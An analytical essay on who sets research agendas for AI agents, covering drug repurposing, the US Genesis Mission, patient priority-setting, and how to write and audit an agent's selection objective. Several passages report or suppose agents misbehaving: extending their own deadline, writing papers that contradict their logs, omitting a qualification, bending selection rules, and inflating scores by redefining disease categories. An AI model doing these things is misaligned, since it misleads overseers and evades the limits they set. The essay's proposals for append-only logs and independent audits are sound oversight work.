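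TxGNN made more accurate predictions than eight other models, and many of its top choices matched drugs that doctors already prescribed off-label. But researchers can check a prediction only if they know the right answer, so to imitate an untreated disease, they take one with a known treatment and hide that treatment from the model. Diseases with known treatments are probably better understood than those without, so the model may do worse on the untreated diseases it was designed for.

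Every Cure faces the same difficulty. In *v0.2.2* (2024), an early release of MATRIX, engineers balanced the training and test data by drug, but that alone doesn't test how the models handle a disease with no treatment in the training data. *Comprehensive evaluation of pure and hybrid collaborative filtering in drug repurposing* (2025) argues that developers should test whether models work on cases unlike their training data. It found that one family of methods, related to those that recommend films, seemed to work well on such cases.

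MATRIX is separate from TxGNN, but Zitnik, whose group developed TxGNN, sits on Every Cure's technical advisory council. Every Cure also lists her group's knowledge graph among its sources.

Better data would also help. *The Pharmome Map* (2025) describes EvE Bio's ongoing work to measure how approved drugs act on many proteins. These measurements could fill gaps on the drug side of the graph, but they won't show which proteins matter in a disease whose cause is unknown.

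### Paying for the trials

ARPA-H's new funding comes to about $2.5 million for each of the 30 planned studies. The Portfolio-to-Impact figures imply that taking ten existing drugs through trials would cost about $136 million, allowing for the ones that fail early, and would produce about three launches. Every Cure may need less, because trials for rare diseases tend to be small and some of its treatments already have evidence from patients.

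Other funders offer much smaller amounts. Cures Within Reach's *AI Validation* invites doctors to propose trials of AI-predicted uses, with budgets of up to $100,000. That is less than 1% of Santoro's average cost for a first test of whether a drug works. A small trial of a cheap drug can still show whether a larger one is worthwhile. Cures Within Reach (2026) reports that research it had funded attracted a further $17 million in 2025, but it could fund only 16% of the requests it received that year.

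Every Cure aims to advance treatments for 15 to 25 diseases by 2030. By its own count, about 14,000 diseases have no approved drug.

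## Who sets the agenda: the US Genesis Mission and the alternatives

Every Cure takes public money but decides for itself which diseases to work on, whereas the US government picks the problems for the Genesis Mission. President Trump launched the mission in November 2025 to build a shared research platform from federal supercomputers, datasets, AI models and automated laboratories. The goal is to double the productivity of American science within a decade.

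Agents will do some of the Genesis Mission's research. The Department of Energy, which runs it, has adapted an agent for the mission's platform. The agent, called URSA, was developed at Los Alamos National Laboratory. It can start from a high-level objective, plan the research, propose hypotheses and run computational experiments, so whoever writes the objective has a lot of influence over what the agent studies.

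### How officials choose the challenges

The Federal Register's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) contains the full executive order, which lays down how officials choose the mission's research "challenges":

1. Within 60 days, the Secretary of Energy lists at least 20 challenges of national importance that the mission might help to solve. They must span fields including advanced manufacturing, biotechnology, critical materials, nuclear energy, quantum information science and semiconductors.
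2. Within another 30 days, the president's science adviser reviews the list and expands it with other agencies, which can propose their own challenges.
3. The agencies use the platform for research that fits the list.
4. Every year, the Secretary updates the list to reflect progress, new national needs and "alignment with my Administration's research and development priorities".

Officials don't have to consult the public, patients or scientists outside government at any of these steps, although they may. The Secretary must report each year on results such as scientific advances, publications and prototypes, but the order doesn't require the report to include how many people benefited or which challenges officials turned down.

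In February 2026 the Department of Energy published its first 26 Genesis Mission challenges. According to *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026), the department selected each one for its potential to bring "measurable benefits for the American people" and to make use of the mission's AI platforms, facilities and partnerships. Eleven of the 26 titles in the department's *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges* concern nuclear energy, nuclear weapons or other nuclear work, and none is mainly about health. The department is responsible for the country's nuclear weapons, so this is roughly what one would expect.

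By July more than 15 agencies had joined, and the list had grown to 33. The Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission* divides them into five groups:

| Group | Challenges | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Health | 4 | Causes of chronic disease; childhood cancer |
| Industry | 5 | Critical minerals; data centres |
| Infrastructure and energy | 7 | Nuclear power; the electricity grid |
| Discovery | 8 | Quantum algorithms; particle accelerators |
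| Security | 9 | Weapon design; detection of biological threats |

Each challenge comes with about a page explaining the problem, how AI could help, why the agencies are well placed to work on it, and the likely national impact. These pages are most useful for estimating two parts of the ranking formula, the chance of success and whether anyone else would do the work. According to the entry on nuclear waste, for example, no other institution could use the department's 30 years of operating data.

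The entries contain much less information about benefits and costs. A few give the size of the problem, such as a $540 billion liability for cleaning up nuclear sites, or the roughly 15,000 American children diagnosed with cancer each year. But none includes an estimate of what the research would cost or a comparison with another challenge, so a reader can't tell why childhood cancer has its own challenge while chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, despite its heavy burden, isn't mentioned. IFP (the Institute for Progress, a US think tank) recommends choosing challenges that use the government's strengths and offer quantifiable outcomes, and the list meets the first criterion better than the second.

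### The mission after one year

The White House's *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026) describes the federal commitments, including research awards, datasets and facilities. The Department of War, the administration's name for the Department of Defense, expects to commit more than $1.5 billion over two years. Industry partners have promised another $2.5 billion in computing, access to models and other support.

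Officials choose the challenges, but scientists propose projects within them. The department selected 278 of the more than 5,000 proposals it received after its March call. GovCon Wire's *White House Commits Over $5B to Expand Genesis AI Mission* (2026) reports that universities lead 168 of these, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and nonprofits four. By October there were 297 projects at 369 institutions, according to the Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026).

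The first-phase grants are worth $500,000 to $750,000 and last nine months. Nine months is long enough to test software but too short for most experiments on living things, so the grants may favour quick results, as patents do for drug companies. Longer second-phase projects could correct this.

Congress has been less enthusiastic than the White House. The mission's director, Darío Gil, says a shortage of money is limiting its impact (Wilkinson, 2026, *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*). Both chambers rejected a request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office. A Senate draft would allow about $467.8 million for Genesis work across three offices, but Congress had not passed a final budget by late November.

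Gil has also disputed reports that his office is diverting other research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the reports are right, the list of challenges also affects which other research loses money, and an assessment of the mission would have to count that loss.

### Climate research and the builders' priorities

Emmanuel Jeannot, a computer scientist at the French institute Inria, argues in *The Industrialization of Research* (2026) that a platform like Genesis changes who decides what scientists study. Thousands of researchers have traditionally followed their own curiosity, despite pressure from funders and fashion. This is inefficient, but it led to discoveries that no committee had asked for, such as penicillin and the link between a stomach bacterium and ulcers. A small number of politicians and companies decided to build Genesis,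 so its agenda, he writes, is "the agenda of the institutions that built it".

Jeannot expects that once most science depends on large AI platforms, questions outside the platforms' agenda will become slower to answer and harder to fund, even if nobody bans them. A later government can change the priorities, but it inherits the machines and data that the earlier one chose. Companies that supply the tools also have reasons to prefer profitable problems that computers can handle.

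His main example is climate research, which he calls a deliberate blind spot. Neither published list has a challenge on climate change. Energy Secretary Chris Wright, who draws up the list, had also picked five climate contrarians to write a report on global warming, and his own department's experts criticised the report (Waldman, 2026, *DOE scientists blasted climate report ordered up by boss*). Undark (2025) reported that proposed federal budgets would end climate-related uses of E3SM, the department's detailed computer model of the Earth.

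Genesis still uses the science behind climate research. The challenge on water supplies uses E3SM, and the E3SM project reports that its researchers are working on 13 Genesis projects, on subjects such as clouds, storms and flooding. Some of that work should improve climate models too. But the predictions required for the water challenge cover weeks to years, while the most important effects of greenhouse gases develop over decades. The challenge also presents water mainly as something the country needs to produce more energy. Officials are using the same model to answer a different question, which supports Jeannot's general argument better than a complete absence of climate science would.

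The two lists also support him. All four health challenges appeared after other agencies joined, which suggests that the agenda depends heavily on who takes part. At least four of the 33 entries mention the needs of data centres, which the AI industry would welcome. This doesn't show that companies influenced the list, since officials have their own reasons to want cheaper electricity and more computer chips.

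Jeannot's prediction about the rest of science is more speculative. Federal and industry commitments to Genesis come to about $7.5 billion, some of it spread over several years, rather than the tens of billions he describes. The $7.5 billion is about a sixth of the National Institutes of Health's 2026 budget. Scientists who want to study something else can still apply elsewhere for funding. That could change, because a White House report calls for shifting federal funding away from universities and towards individual scientists and AI-powered research systems, according to The Next Web's *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research*.

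### Governments, companies, donors or scientists

Elected governments have a good claim to direct public computing. Taxpayers bought the supercomputers, and there isn't enough time on them for everyone, so somebody has to set priorities. Voters can remove a government whose choices they dislike, and Congress can refuse to pay, as it partly has here. Governments can also work on problems that no company would take on, such as old nuclear waste. The White House also argues that federal agencies already have the data and computing needed for these challenges and can achieve more by combining them. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, holds health records and genetic data that it couldn't simply give to a private laboratory.

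The government has also published its list and given some reasons for it. OpenAI has not done this for the 4,000 mathematics problems it gave its model.

However, elections are a very weak way to control a research agenda. People vote on taxes, immigration, prices and much else, and hardly anyone will change their vote because of a challenge on particle accelerators. Governments also answer only to their own citizens. The July list doesn't mention malaria or tuberculosis, although both would rank high on a list based on worldwide disease burden.

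Companies and donors can move faster than governments and take up causes that governments ignore. DNDi's sleeping sickness drugs exist largely because donors were willing to pay for them. Having a variety of donors also makes science less dependent on one government's judgment. But companies choose problems to make money, gain publicity or test their products, as with much of OpenAI's mathematics, and people who disagree with a foundation can't vote out its trustees. Companies can also influence a public programme without choosing its topics. They lead few Genesis projects, but scientists who get free access to a company's models have a reason to ask questions those models can answer. IBM has promised up to $50 million in access to its quantum computers and also leads one of the projects.

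Scientists know the most about what is feasible, and Jeannot would like them to keep much of their freedom. But his examples of lucky discoveries are all successes, as are Anthropic's. Penicillin also depended on planning, because it was of little use to patients until a team at Oxford developed it and wartime governments backed mass production. Scientists left to themselves crowd together too, often around topics with plenty of data.

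Some division of labour seems sensible. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, propose that public institutions and affected communities should have authority over the goals and uses of research, while researchers have authority over hypotheses, methods and interpretation. They accept that the boundary is blurred. For example, how much evidence a drug needs before doctors use it depends partly on how bad a mistake would be.

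### Asking patients and clinicians

The James Lind Alliance, which began in Britain in 2004, has a method for giving affected people a say. It brings patients, carers and clinicians together to agree on the ten most important unanswered questions about a condition. A typical partnership works like this:

1. A steering group of patients, carers and clinicians decides which questions are in scope.
2. A survey asks people with experience of the condition what they want research to answer.
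3. Staff merge similar questions and check them against existing research, so that nobody funds a study of something already known.
4. A second survey cuts the long list to about 25 questions.
5. At a workshop, small mixed groups rank the remaining questions. The organisers combine the rankings, reshuffle the groups and have them rank the questions again, before everyone agrees on a top ten.

Researchers who don't treat patients can advise but usually don't vote, and drug companies do not take part. The Parkinson's disease partnership ranked treatments for balance problems and falls first, rather than a cure or a way to slow the disease.

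Crowe, Fenton and colleagues (2015), in *Patients', clinicians' and the research communities' priorities for treatment research*, compared the priorities of 14 of these partnerships with registered trials. They counted how many of the treatments in each were drugs, vaccines or other biological products:

| Where the treatments came from | Drugs, vaccines and biologicals |
|---|---|
| Patients' and clinicians' priorities | 23 of 126 (18%) |
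| Non-commercial trials | 397 of 1,069 (37%) |
| Commercial trials | 689 of 798 (86%) |

The commercial figure is unsurprising because a firm can't patent exercise or better advice. The non-commercial figure is more worrying. Those funders don't need to make a profit, yet drugs made up twice as large a share of their trials as of the priorities.

The trials may still have been the right ones. Regulators demand several trials of a new drug but none of a new exercise class, so drugs would make up more of the trials even if everyone agreed on what mattered. Patients also tend to ask about treatments they have heard of, and nobody can request a drug that doesn't exist yet. But a research agent that learned what matters from trial registries would learn to favor drugs much more strongly than patients and clinicians do.

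The method is limited as a way to set a whole agenda. Each partnership covers one condition or area of care, so a funder can't use it to decide whether asthma matters more than malaria. Partnerships also often take more than a year, and people with the time and confidence to attend a workshop are unlikely to be typical patients.

### An AI that knows what people want

AI could in principle get around these limits. Heidari and Mohseni raise an objection to their own view: scientists and funders already choose most questions with little input from the people affected, so an AI that perfectly understood human values might choose better.

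The proposal has many advantages. A system could interview millions of people in their own languages, including parents in malaria regions who have no vote in Washington. It could ask follow-up questions when someone's answers conflicted, and give a quiet patient the same weight as a confident one. It could also compare thousands of diseases, which no workshop could do. If its choices matched what people cared about better than an official's would, insisting that the official decide would leave some patients without treatments they could have had.

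Heidari and Mohseni accept the premise that an AI could predict our values, and they welcome systems that collect preferences and suggest agendas. But they follow the philosopher Philip Kitcher in holding that people work out what matters partly by deliberating with one another, so they argue that values aren't fixed facts to be discovered. They compare this to an election. Even if an AI could predict the winner with certainty, announcing the result wouldn't replace the vote, because the winner's authority comes from citizens deliberating and voting.

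They think people should deliberate about major priorities, but they don't want a public debate about every experiment. People can delegate many routine choices, as long as they set the standards, give reasons for the proposals they adopt, and keep real power to reject the others. When people overrule the AI, they should do so openly.

The reply is persuasive as an ideal, and the James Lind Alliance shows that deliberation about research is possible. But it is a weak defence of present practice, because the election analogy holds only if there is an election to replace. No public vote or required consultation produced the 33 Genesis challenges. If a research agenda gets its authority from deliberation among the people affected, the Energy Secretary's list has very little, and an AI that had interviewed a million people might have more. Heidari and Mohseni admit that current practice falls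 short and conclude that deliberation should become more inclusive, which is a good aim but doesn't settle who should choose in the meantime.

They could instead defend the Secretary by saying he is accountable. Congress can question him and cut his budget, and a court case made public the emails in which his experts criticised the climate report. Nobody can hold an AI accountable in these ways, although they can hold its operator responsible. But this argument works only for Americans, and gives a malaria patient in Malawi no reason to prefer the Secretary's judgement.

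It is also unclear how much benefit people should give up to set the research agenda themselves. Heidari and Mohseni allow speed to take priority over human understanding when the need is extremely urgent. That exception could apply nearly all the time for some diseases, such as malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people every year.

A more practical objection to letting the AI choose is that nobody could check whether it had understood our values without asking people. Current models give little reason for confidence, since the AI agents in the *HybridQuestion* vote overlooked a question that most of the professors considered important. An influential system could also shape the preferences it predicts, just as a citation forecast can affect which papers get cited.

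The annual update of the Genesis list would be a good chance to test both views. Before the Secretary revises it, the department could ask an AI to predict what a representative group of Americans would choose. It could then bring such a group together, give them time with experts, and compare the prediction with their answers before and after discussion. If discussion barely changed their minds and the AI predicted their answers well, officials could rely on its predictions for smaller decisions. If people changed their minds in ways the AI missed, Heidari and Mohseni would have evidence that deliberation does something a forecast can't. Either way, the Secretary would have to publicly explain any decision to ignore what the group wanted.

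## How to write a selection objective and audit it

Whoever sets a research agenda has to turn it into instructions an agent can follow. A selection objective is the set of criteria, written or learned, that an agent or the people directing it use to rank possible problems. If the operator leaves a question open, the agent will settle it by habit, by the wording of the prompt or by whatever data are easiest to get. Outsiders can also check the agent's choices against a written objective.

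### Seven things to write down

An objective for an operator funding health research might read like this:

1. Everyone's health counts equally, wherever they live.
2. The measure of benefit is DALYs averted over 20 years.
3. A project's score is its chance of success, times the DALYs it would avert, times the chance that nobody else would solve the problem soon, divided by its cost.
4. Cost includes trials, laboratory work and the time of the experts who check the results, as well as computing.
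5. Exploratory projects get 10% of the budget and don't need a score.
6. Agents may not start any project on the exclusion list, however high it scores.
7. Only a named committee can change these rules, and it publishes each change with the date and the reason.

Another operator could reasonably write different rules. A national health service may count only its own patients, and a battery laboratory needs a different measure. The agent can't guess these choices. It also helps to list the proxies the agent must not use in place of the measure, such as citations or the number of drug candidates that pass a cell test.

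The case for an exploration budget is that a ranking rewards only benefits that someone can already foresee. Air Street Press' *Beyond hill climbing*, a newsletter from an AI investor, reports a talk in which the researcher Raileanu argued that a search aimed too narrowly at one goal misses the intermediate discoveries that lead to it. Her remedy, borrowed from evolution, is a system that keeps a population of candidate solutions, varies them, and rewards novelty and diversity as well as performance. She quoted Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman's claim that "No prerequisite to any major invention was invented with that invention in mind." Many useful discoveries clearly did begin as work on something else, but the quoted claim is too strong, since physicists developed ways of enriching uranium because they wanted a bomb.

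A separate budget is better than a novelty bonus in the main score, because a bonus could let surprise outweigh usefulness. The 10% is a guess, and the operator should expect to revise it. The agent should have to label each project before scoring it, because otherwise it could relabel a low-scoring project as exploratory.

Hazard exclusions also belong outside the score. If danger were one more term in the formula, a large enough expected benefit could outweigh it, and the agent would often estimate both itself. As the cryptography cases suggest, the list of exclusions should cover specific activities, not whole subjects. It should also include a procedure for when an agent runs into something dangerous halfway through a permitted project. The agent could stop, tell a named person, and keep the details out of any log other agents can read.

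The rule about changes matters because small edits can have large effects. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, nearly all the candidate questions changed subject after Fujimura added a one-sentence hint, although other instructions changed too. Before the main runs, Fujimura froze the instructions and recorded a hash of every file. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. An operator can publish the hash without the file, and an auditor can later use it to confirm that nobody altered the file.

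The agent shouldn't be able to change its own limits, even by accident. In three of Fujimura's runs, software automatically shortened the agent's conversation history. The agent then mistook an old message for a new one and extended its own deadline by up to 260 seconds. This did no harm, but the same mistake could affect a budget or an exclusion, so separate software should enforce these limits.

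### Three diseases and one doubtful number

Suppose the operator is comparing three invented projects:

| | Crowded cancer | Parasitic disease | Ultra-rare disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| DALYs averted if it succeeds | 100,000 | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Chance that others solve it soon | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Cost | $10 million | $10 million | $1 million |
| **DALYs averted per $1 million** | **300** | **900** | **500** |
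| The same, ignoring what others do | 3,000 | 1,000 | 500 |

N in the ranking formula is 1 minus the third row. For the cancer project, the calculation is:

0.3 × 100,000 × (1 − 0.9) ÷ 10 = 300

The parasitic disease ranks first and the cancer last. Without the counterfactual term, the cancer would rank first, with three times the score of the parasitic disease. An agent that considers only the chance of success, the benefit and the cost would therefore choose the project that makes the least difference per dollar.

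The ranking depends heavily on the 0.9, which is an estimate. If the chance that others solve the cancer problem is 0.7, the cancer project scores 900 and ties with the parasitic disease. If the chance is between 0.7 and about 0.83, the cancer project comes second.

Lowering the estimate from 0.9 to 0.7 raises N from 0.1 to 0.3, which triples the score. For the parasitic disease, a change of the same size, from 0.1 to 0.3, only lowers the score from 900 to 700. Estimates of what others will do therefore need the most care in crowded fields, where researchers who want funding have a reason to say their rivals are on the wrong track.

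It may be easier to estimate a project's lead over its rivals in years. Suppose the cancer treatment would avert 5,000 DALYs a year for 20 years, and rivals would certainly produce an equally good one two years later. If the project succeeds, it contributes two years of benefit, or 10,000 DALYs, which gives the same score as N = 0.1. A lead of six years gives the same score as N = 0.3. An expert can judge from registered trials whether rivals are two or six years behind, but few people have any feel for the difference between N = 0.1 and N = 0.3.

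Other parts of the objective can also reverse the order. If the operator counts only Americans, who almost never catch the parasite, the parasitic disease scores close to zero. The ultra-rare disease then comes first if Americans make up a similar share of its patients and of the cancer patients. Or suppose the operator has plenty of money but few specialists, and the cancer project needs 600 hours of their time, the parasitic disease project 3,000 and the ultra-rare disease project 250. The cancer project averts 5 DALYs per specialist hour, against 3 for the parasitic disease and 2 for the ultra-rare one, so it comes first even with N at 0.1.

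A funder who wants to favour very small groups of patients can also see that the ultra-rare project needs a bonus of more than 1.8 times its score to come first.

Agents don't automatically avoid crowded problems. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a research agent that chose its own problem and worked on it without help for 1 hour and 42 minutes, at a cost of $9.86. It picked one on which many agents had already pushed the public record from 216 to 223 in five weeks. The system's audit first failed the project because the agent was using an outdated record, which prevented a false discovery. The problem passed on the second attempt, after the audit confirmed that it was still open and the record was current. But other agents can be close to solving a problem that is still open, so the operator needs a separate check for crowding.

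### Anthropic's instructions for scientists

Anthropic's *Knowledge-work-plugins scientific-problem-selection* is a free set of instructions for Claude on helping a scientist choose or rescue a project, rather than on choosing its own. Anthropic released it in October 2025, according to Scripps AI Enablement's *scientific-problem-selection*. The instructions follow a 2024 *Cell* paper by Michael Fischbach and Christopher Walsh, which grew out of a framework and course the two had developed.

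Claude first asks for the idea in a sentence or two and restates it. It then asks what exactly the scientist wants to do, how, why it would be a big deal if it worked, and what the main risks are. The full process has nine parts and takes one to six weeks. The argument for spending so long is that a mediocre problem limits what even brilliant work can achieve, yet scientists typically take days to choose a problem and years to solve it.

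The main file places ideas on two axes, the likelihood of success and the impact if successful. These are p and B in the ranking formula. The rest of the specification is mostly missing from that file:

| Part of the objective | Anthropic's main file |
|---|---|
| Whose benefit counts | Not stated |
| Measure | "Impact", with a separate reference file on success metrics |
| What others would do anyway | Not on either axis |
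| Scarce resource | The scientist's time, but not as part of a score |
| Exploration | Encourages taking risks, with no reserved share |
| Hazard | "Risk" means the risk that the project fails |
| Who may change it | Not stated |

Some of these gaps are reasonable in a conversational tool. Anthropic's *How to use the Scientific Problem Selection Skill with Claude* describes the skill as a collaborator for scientists and engineers at any career stage and in any field, so no single unit of benefit would suit everyone. The scientist can also object to a bad suggestion.

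Fischbach's own advice also goes beyond the two axes. In Stanford News' *How to pick* (2024), he warns against choosing a problem because it is easy and against joining a trend too late. The second warning is a rough version of the counterfactual term. He also tells scientists to be honest about what they are solving for. His example is a stair-climbing wheelchair, which its developers designed for the disabled people it would help most rather than for a wide market.

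The bigger difference is in what counts as a good result. In the main file, success after two years means published results or strong progress, a career that matches the scientist's goals, and time well spent, which is described there as the "ultimate measure". These aims are sensible for a graduate student, the file's primary audience, but they concern private value and scientific prestige, and an agent has no career. An operator who gave an agent these instructions unchanged would still have to specify whose lives the work should improve.

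An agent could use the advice on risk as a quick check before estimating p. The advice is that a project with no risk is merely incremental, but that scientists should avoid or rework one that needs several unlikely things to go right.

### Why an auditor needs the logs

In a selection audit, someone other than the operator checks which problems an agent chose or rejected and why. The auditor can't do this from finished papers, because a paper describes the chosen project and seldom mentions the rejected ones.

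Even faults within a project are hard to find in the paper. The first section gave the overall result from the 2026 version of the study by Luo and colleagues. Their 2025 version reports slightly lower accuracy and shows how it varied between four faults. They gave a language model 200 cases of each fault, half of which really had it, and asked it to say which ones did:

| Fault | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code | False alarms with logs and code |
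|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing unsuitable benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% | 42% |
| Letting test data leak into training | 45.5% | 80.0% | 22% |
| Misusing metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 29% |
| Picking results after seeing the test scores | 53.5% | 70.0% | 27% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% | 30% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was almost useless. Logs and code helped most with leaked data, probably because the code shows which data the program used.

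The false alarms would be a serious problem in practice, where faults may be rarer. Given logs and code, the auditor caught 78.3% of real faults and wrongly flagged 30% of sound projects. If 100 of 1,000 projects had a fault, the auditor would flag about 78 of those and 270 of the other 900, so only 22% of its flags would be correct. That is about twice the share of faulty projects that random checks would find, but somebody would have to review nearly 350 projects.

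The experiment used two research systems, and the auditor was an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, so a current model might do better. Luo and colleagues also planted some faults by hand because the systems rarely or never produced them on their own, and real faults may be harder or easier to spot. All four faults concern how an agent does its research, so the study doesn't measure how well logs reveal a bad choice of problem, although it is hard to see how anyone could detect one without the logs.

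Logs are most useful when they show what the agent planned before it saw the results. Fujimura's agents had to save their plans before running the experiments. In one run, the agent had planned a control with scrambled data and written that it would qualify its conclusion if the control matched the real data. The control did match, but the first draft's abstract presented the finding without the qualification. The reviewing agent noticed the omission because it had the records, and the final paper withdrew the claim.

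For an audit of problem selection, the log should record every candidate problem, its scores and the reasons for them, the version of the objective used, and the money and expert time spent. The log should be append-only, so the agent can add entries but not alter old ones.

An agent's stated reasons may not be its real ones. Lee and colleagues found that some agents wrote papers that contradicted their own logs. Some audit tests avoid relying on stated reasons by changing the agent's instructions and observing what it does.

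### Which tests people have tried

The six tests below differ in how much of a track record they have:

| Test | What researchers have done | Proposal for research agents |
|---|---|---|
| Compare effort with need | Compared public funding and published papers with disease burden | Use spending recorded in agents' logs |
| Inspect rejected candidates | Fujimura logged them with reasons | Have an outsider rescore a sample |
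| Change one sentence | Fujimura did so without controls; Luo and colleagues ran controlled tests on choosing datasets | Run controlled tests on choosing problems |
| Vary the model | Fujimura compared two models in one run each; Bisht and colleagues compared 12 | Repeat the operator's own selection with several models |
| Check forecasts against outcomes | Compared agents' reviews of their papers with experts' reviews in two case studies | Score forecasts of success and of what others will do |
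| Look for redefined categories | Yin tested for this among drug firms | Rescore projects using a fixed list of diseases |

### Effort, need and the rejects

To compare effort with need, an auditor can reuse the funding-to-burden ratio, replacing the government's funding with the agent's effort. The auditor should measure that effort by how much of the scarce resource the agent uses, not by how many papers or hypotheses it produces.

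The auditor should combine the operator's spending with everyone else's and check whether the operator has brought the overall distribution closer to where research could help. One operator's spending doesn't have to match disease burden. If everyone else neglects a disease, an operator may be right to spend its whole budget on it.

An outsider could audit the agent's rejected candidates by scoring a random sample of 50 without seeing the agent's scores. If the outsider would have funded many of them, either the agent isn't following the objective or the objective is unclear. Most of Fujimura's rejects failed for practical reasons, such as a weather archive that required permission to use or a lack of public records to check against. Such reasons can show the operator where to pay for data, for example if "no data available" mostly appears next to diseases of poor countries.

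The record can also show that an agent bent a rule to accept a question. In Fujimura's weather forecast study, the rules required questions to depend on recent technology. The agent noted that people could have studied the mathematical question without it before 2024, but kept the question anyway. That may have been a fair decision, but a reader of the finished paper would have no reason to suspect that the agent had to make one.

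This test misses problems the agent never thought of. To look for those, an auditor could slip in a few unfashionable candidates that score well under the written objective and see where the agent ranks them.

### Changing a sentence or the model

To test the wording, the auditor runs the same selection many times, changes one sentence, and runs it many times again. Someone who doesn't know which version produced which candidates then sorts them by subject. The repeats are essential because agents' choices vary from run to run. In Fujimura's development runs, two with nearly the same research area and selection procedure shared seven similar candidates out of 15. The next run, which included the hint about societal problems, shared none with either of them. This suggests the hint had a real effect, but three runs aren't enough to measure it.

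An auditor should test some edits that ought to change the agent's ranking and some that ought not to. Replacing "everyone" with "Americans" in the objective should make the parasitic disease in the example fall sharply. If it stays first, the agent is ignoring the rule about whose benefit counts. Changing the operator's name or shuffling the list of diseases should not affect the ranking.

Experiments by Luo and colleagues show why shuffling is worth trying. They asked agents to choose four of 20 datasets on which to test a method, and put the list in a new random order each time. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. When the prompt included the best previous score on each dataset, 47.1% of The AI Scientist v2's choices came from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% without those scores. Both are older systems,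 and picking a dataset is a smaller decision than picking a disease. But an agent that favors the top of a list, as Agent Laboratory did, might study asthma far more than tuberculosis if the diseases were listed alphabetically.

The operator can vary the model in the same way, by giving several models the same objective and evidence and looking at where their rankings differ. If only one model's ranking favours Japanese data, as in Fujimura's runs, the operator should state which countries count. Agreement between models is weaker evidence that the ranking is right, since Bisht and colleagues found that models from rival companies generate much the same ideas.

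### Forecasts that someone can check later

Before a project starts, the agent should record its estimates of success, benefit, cost and what others will do. A standard way to grade forecasts of success is the Brier score:

Brier score = average of (forecast − outcome)²

The score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Lower scores are better. Suppose an agent gives each of ten projects a 30% chance of success, and one succeeds. Its score is (9 × 0.09 + 0.49) ÷ 10 = 0.13. A forecast of 10% for each would have scored 0.09.

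That doesn't prove the agent was too optimistic. If each project really had a 30% chance of success, ten projects would still produce one success or none about 15% of the time. The auditor needs far more projects than that, and drug trials take years, so it makes sense to grade forecasts of earlier steps too, such as whether a compound will pass a cell test.

Agents may be poor judges of their own work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents tried to write a paper good enough for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Their internal reviews mostly gave "Weak Reject" to papers that human experts rejected outright. The agents also settled on a direction before the evidence justified it, and harsher reviews might have prompted them to change course instead of making small revisions. This evidence comes from only two case studies, and reviewing a paper differs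 from forecasting a project. Still, an operator who relied on such an agent's estimate of p would probably fund too many weak projects.

The counterfactual estimate is harder to grade, because nobody can see what would have happened without a project that went ahead. But the operator can follow the projects it turned down. If the agent gave 50 of them a 90% chance that others would solve the problem within five years, about 45 should be solved by then. If only 30 are, the agent has been overestimating how likely others are to solve these problems, and the cancer project in the example may have deserved a much higher rank. The projects turned down may differ from those funded, so the operator could also choose at random between projects with nearly equal scores and compare what happens to each.

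### Redefined categories

Drug firms learned to define diseases narrowly to qualify for orphan status, and an agent could do something similar with the counterfactual term. Suppose it replaces the crowded cancer with one genetic subtype that few groups study by name. It can then argue that the chance of others solving the problem is only 0.2. If it still counts the benefit to everyone with the cancer, the score rises from 300 to:

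0.3 × 100,000 × 0.8 ÷ 10 = 2,400

The project now appears the best of the three, although the laboratory work may not have changed. If the subtype accounts for a tenth of the benefit and the agent counts only that tenth, the score is 240, slightly lower than before.

The auditor can look for this by scoring every project twice, first with the agent's own categories and then with a list of diseases that someone else drew up beforehand. Any project that scores much higher under the agent's categories needs a closer look. If the narrow definition is good science, the agent should be able to show that rival treatments for the wider disease wouldn't help those patients. If they would, the people working on those treatments are competitors too, and the chance that others solve the problem should go back up to 0.9.
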